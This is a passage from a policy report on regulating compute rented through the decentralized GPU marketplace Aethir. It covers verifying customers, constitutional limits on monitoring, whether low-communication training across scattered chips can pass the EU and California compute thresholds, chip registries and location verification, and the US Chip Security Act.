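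A developer that puts a valuable model on a rented server has to trust both the host, which controls the building and could open the server, and Aethir, which manages who can log in. When Nanos and colleagues reviewed the service, Aethir had no security compliance attestation, in which an outside auditor confirms that a company has suitable safeguards. Customers therefore could not easily judge whether Aethir had proper access controls. Nanos and colleagues thought that Aethir could quickly improve its rating by getting an attestation and offering newer GPUs. An audit of Aethir alone would still reveal little about the locks and staff at some 200 locations.

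Aethir is much better suited to keeping records. It receives the buyer's application and payment, and knows which server the buyer rented and for how long. It also tells hosts to keep an inventory of their chips. Together these records would show how much total processing performance (TPP) each customer was renting across the whole network, which no single host could calculate. Heim and Egan point out that billing data already measures computing use. This applies to Aethir too, provided that a regulator can establish which of the companies and foundations behind it has the data and must hand it over.

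Verification looks weaker. Aethir may learn who a buyer is from its application form, but the November rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The form alone cannot establish that, so someone would have to check company registers or ownership documents. Aethir's co-founder has described the company as selective about whom it serves, but this research would cost a lot relative to the fee for a small rental.

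Hosts are poorly equipped to fill this gap. The owner of a single server has no compliance department and cannot directly see the customer's other rentals. Neither the host nor Aethir routinely checks what the customer is doing. Aethir's monitoring covers the health of the machine, so Aethir would need further evidence to verify a customer's claim that it was running a recommender system, which the rule exempts.

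A host can cut off a customer by switching off its server, and Aethir can refuse the customer's next rental and could probably block the current one through its remote access. Aethir also has financial leverage over hosts that an ordinary reseller lacks. It already confiscates the stake of a host whose hardware falls short of its specification, and could presumably do the same to a host that kept serving a customer after Aethir told it to stop. That would require changing the network's rules, and someone would first have to identify the customer as one to cut off.

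A regulator that wanted one change from Aethir should probably ask for proof of who owns the customer before the rental begins. The record keeping mostly exists already, and enforcement is of little use if the regulator doesn't know whom to enforce against.

### Constitutional limits on monitoring customers

Checking a customer's identity also raises fewer constitutional problems in the United States than monitoring what the customer computes. Lu, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, considers the objections that monitoring could violate customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches and providers' First Amendment protection against being forced to speak.

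The Fourth Amendment objection is strongest when the government wants the contents of a customer's work. Courts have long held that people lose much of their protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, a principle called the third-party doctrine. Lu thinks this probably allows the government to collect usage figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. The doctrine is less likely to cover encrypted training data, because encryption shows that the customer expected the data to stay private. A provider that searched its customers' files only because the government required it might also count as a government agent, and the constitutional limits on government searches would then apply to it.

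Lu expects courts applying the First Amendment to accept a duty to disclose routine data but to be more suspicious of a duty to give subjective opinions. The 2024 KYC proposal raised the second problem because it would have required providers to report models with dangerous capabilities without settling how to identify them, and a provider might have had to inspect the customer's data to find out. Lu considers a duty to build decryption tools the most vulnerable, since courts have treated computer code as a form of expression and the government would be compelling a company to write it.

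These objections do little to protect Aethir from the kind of check it would most need to make, which covers a customer's parent company and the number of chips it rents. Both are ordinary business facts, and Aethir already has its own reasons to count the chips. A rule that made Aethir inspect the software on its hosts' servers would be much easier to challenge, at least for Americans. The Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad, and that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer renting a server in Japan could therefore expect little help from either amendment, and a foundation in Panama might not get much more.

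## Whether scattered chips can train models above the compute thresholds

A developer could train a large model through Aethir without scattering the work. Aethir offers chips in about 200 locations, but the developer could rent a cluster that one host keeps in a single building, where fast cables connect the chips, and train on it as on any other cloud.

Axe Compute's April contract is for a cluster of this kind. Even if its 2,304 B300 chips were no faster than H100s, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over four months. A regulator looking for such a run could visit a single building and question a publicly listed company.

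Training one model on chips at many sites is a different problem from renting those chips out, because the sites must keep exchanging updates over connections much slower than those inside a data center. The availability of thousands of H100s on a marketplace doesn't show that they can train a model together, and a training run over the internet can succeed without a marketplace like Aethir's. Debates about decentralized computing often treat the two problems as one.

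### How low-communication training works

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. The groups share their adjustments after every step to keep the copies identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one update is 20 GB and takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, and computing each step took about 23 seconds. If the groups exchanged updates after every step at 1 gigabit per second, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

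Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging updates far less often. Each group trains its own copy for 500 steps without contacting the others, then sends only the total change in its parameters since the last exchange. The method averages the changes from all the groups, applies the average to a shared model, and sends the result to every group for the next 500 steps. In the example above, sending for 160 seconds once every 500 steps averages 0.32 seconds a step.

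In the main experiment, which used eight groups and a model with 150 million parameters, training the copies separately between updates produced a slightly better model than ordinary training with the same amount of computing and data. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

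When Douillard and colleagues went from eight groups to 64, they used eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, so many small sites may add much less than their chip count suggests. The largest model they tested also had only 400 million parameters.

Memory is another constraint, because each group must hold a complete copy of the model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a host with one server of eight H100s, which together have 640 GB, could train a model of roughly 40 billion parameters at most. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) try to remove this limit by giving each worker only one section of the model to train. Their model came close to an ordinarily trained one at predicting text, but the experiment was small and ran on a single GPU, so it provides little evidence yet about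 large models.

### What developers have trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what was then the largest model trained collaboratively over the internet. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about one twentieth of the EU threshold and one two-hundredth of California's.

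Anyone with the required hardware, at least eight B200 chips, could join, and at least 70 participants did. Participants trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, the figure was 82% with a model one seventh the size.

Most of the difference came from compression. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, rounded each to 2 bits, and added whatever this left out to the next round. This shrank each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB, a factor of 146.

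Since strangers were contributing, the developers also needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A validator tested updates on small samples of data to see whether they improved the model. It also gave participants a negative score if their updates helped more on random data than on the data assigned to them, a sign that they had copied someone else. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, and from 16.9 on average. Although the run was open to everyone, it still relied on a central validator to choose whose work to use and on central storage for the updates, run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company.

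The table compares the result with INTELLECT-1 and with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday description. The compute figures use the same six-operations estimate.

| Model | Trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6×10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
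| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | In one cluster | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches the conventional models and took somewhat less computing to train. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the models were trained on different data and better data could hide a loss in performance from the training method. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it in 2026 is far behind the leading ones. Still, the run is good evidence that slow connections no longer rule out training at this scale.

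Reaching the thresholds is mostly a matter of chips and time. At the reported pace, Covenant-72B's training would have taken about 80 days, and the same participants would need more than four years to reach 10^25 operations. A larger group could do it sooner. Compute for these runs grew eightfold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and if that continued, a run would pass the EU threshold around the beginning of 2028. But this forecast is based on only two runs, and it depends on finding enough participants. Kryś and colleagues point out that Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, once gathered about 280,000 GPUs, but they caution that AI training is very different work.

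The modelling study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) concludes that distributed training could exceed the existing compute thresholds, but at steeply rising cost.

### How far Aethir's chips would go

Suppose the 3,000 H100s CoinDesk credited to Aethir in 2025 stood in one building, and one customer rented them all for 90 days. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, they would perform about 9×10^24 operations, just short of the EU threshold and about one eleventh of California's. At Aethir's example price, the rental would cost $8.1 million.

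Aethir may have more chips than this. A single cluster of 12,300 H100s, the number estimated from its 2025 revenue, would pass the EU threshold in 24 days and California's in about eight months.

Aethir could not easily take on either of these jobs. The chips are not in one building, and Aethir advertises 95% utilization, which would leave only 150 of the 3,000 idle at a time. In 90 days, 150 H100s could perform about 4.6×10^23 operations, almost exactly what Covenant-72B used. To get many more chips, a customer would have to wait for other rentals to end or persuade Aethir to put its job first. Communication between sites would then slow training somewhat, and the model would probably be somewhat worse if most of the hosts were small.

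On these numbers, a model above the EU threshold is more likely to be trained on one large cluster rented through a marketplace than on chips scattered among the marketplace's hosts. That could change if Aethir's fleet grew several times larger, or if a developer combined Aethir's chips with those of other networks.

### What chip tracking would add

Even with low-communication training, a large run needs many chips. A regulator who knew where the world's advanced chips were and who owned them could at least estimate how large an undetected training run might be.

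A chip registry would provide that information by recording each chip's identity and owner from manufacture to destruction. Ansari thinks this is achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips below 14 nanometers in 2023. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), has proposed a modest version in which companies would notify BIS whenever they export, reexport or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS thinks BIS could require this under its existing powers.

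Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how inspectors could check such records by tracing random samples of chips. They suggest that small users might be exempt. An exemption would spare the owner of a single server much paperwork, but it suits networks like Aethir's badly, because 375 such owners would together have 3,000 chips. A registry could avoid the problem by requiring the marketplace to report for its hosts.

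Location verification would test whether a chip is where the registry lists it by timing the chip's responses to a server at a known place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds this harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. The imprecision matters more close to China. A chip shown to be within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore cannot be in mainland China, but one within the same distance of Seoul could be anywhere in much of eastern China.

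The cost looks manageable. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers around the world, and H100s already have security features that could sign the answers. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026. They judge signal-based checks combined with physical inspections to be the most robust option, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They expect it to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but think its shortcomings have received too little attention.

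The main shortcoming of location verification for Aethir is that it only locates the chip. It would be more reliable than Aethir's check of internet addresses at exposing a host in China who claimed to be in Malaysia. But if a Chinese company rented a server in Japan, location verification would only confirm that the server was in Japan. Enforcing the November 2026 rule would therefore still require checking who owns the customer.

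Ansari notes that physical inspections are possible now, but they take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. They also work better on declared sites than on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues warn that decentralized training makes hidden clusters harder to find, because inspectors rely on satellite images or other clues, and small sites provide fewer of them. Aethir's hosts should be easier to find, since Aethir asks them to record where their GPUs are. If 20 of 200 sites had false records, inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one with a false record.

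Whistleblower programs don't depend on finding the site. A government could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards for evidence of an illegal training run or a false declaration. Baker and colleagues think this could remain effective even when a developer splits its work among many small clusters, partly because very decentralized projects would involve many accomplices. They are less sure how well it would work against a small, loyal group.

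Rented chips complicate this argument. The GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors from OpenAI and the Llama 3 report lists 529, whereas the Covenant-72B paper has nine authors. Covenant-72B's participants knew what they were joining, but a host on Aethir normally doesn't know what its customer is computing, so it has little to report. A reward would be more likely to bring in information from the developer's staff, or from Aethir employees who noticed one customer renting servers from dozens of hosts.

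### The Chip Security Act

The main U.S. proposal for chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version is looser. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand. Shao (2026) argues in a New York University law journal that the bill's ambiguous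 language and lack of enforcement mechanisms could defeat its purpose and harm American chipmakers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His account fits Ansari's view that H100s could support location checks.

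Supporters and researchers also differ on who should hold the chips' location data. The Center for AI Safety, which defends the bill, stresses that companies would keep the data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of a problem. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That seems better suited to Aethir's hosts, some of whom may have bought their chips second-hand from sellers who no longer have a reason to track them.

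The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the step (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed to include them, and Congress was expected to release the full text within days. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would for at least 18 months bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

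Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not cover most of the chips Aethir has now. The committee's text applies to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. An H100 that has been in a Japanese data center since 2024 would apparently not be covered until its owner sold or moved it. Baker and colleagues likewise say existing chips "would be a challenge" for any system that tracks chips from the factory, though they think officials could perhaps verify the location and ownership of many of them later. Aethir could speed this up by making location checks a condition of joining its network, as it already does with remote login. Hosts with H100s might need only new software.
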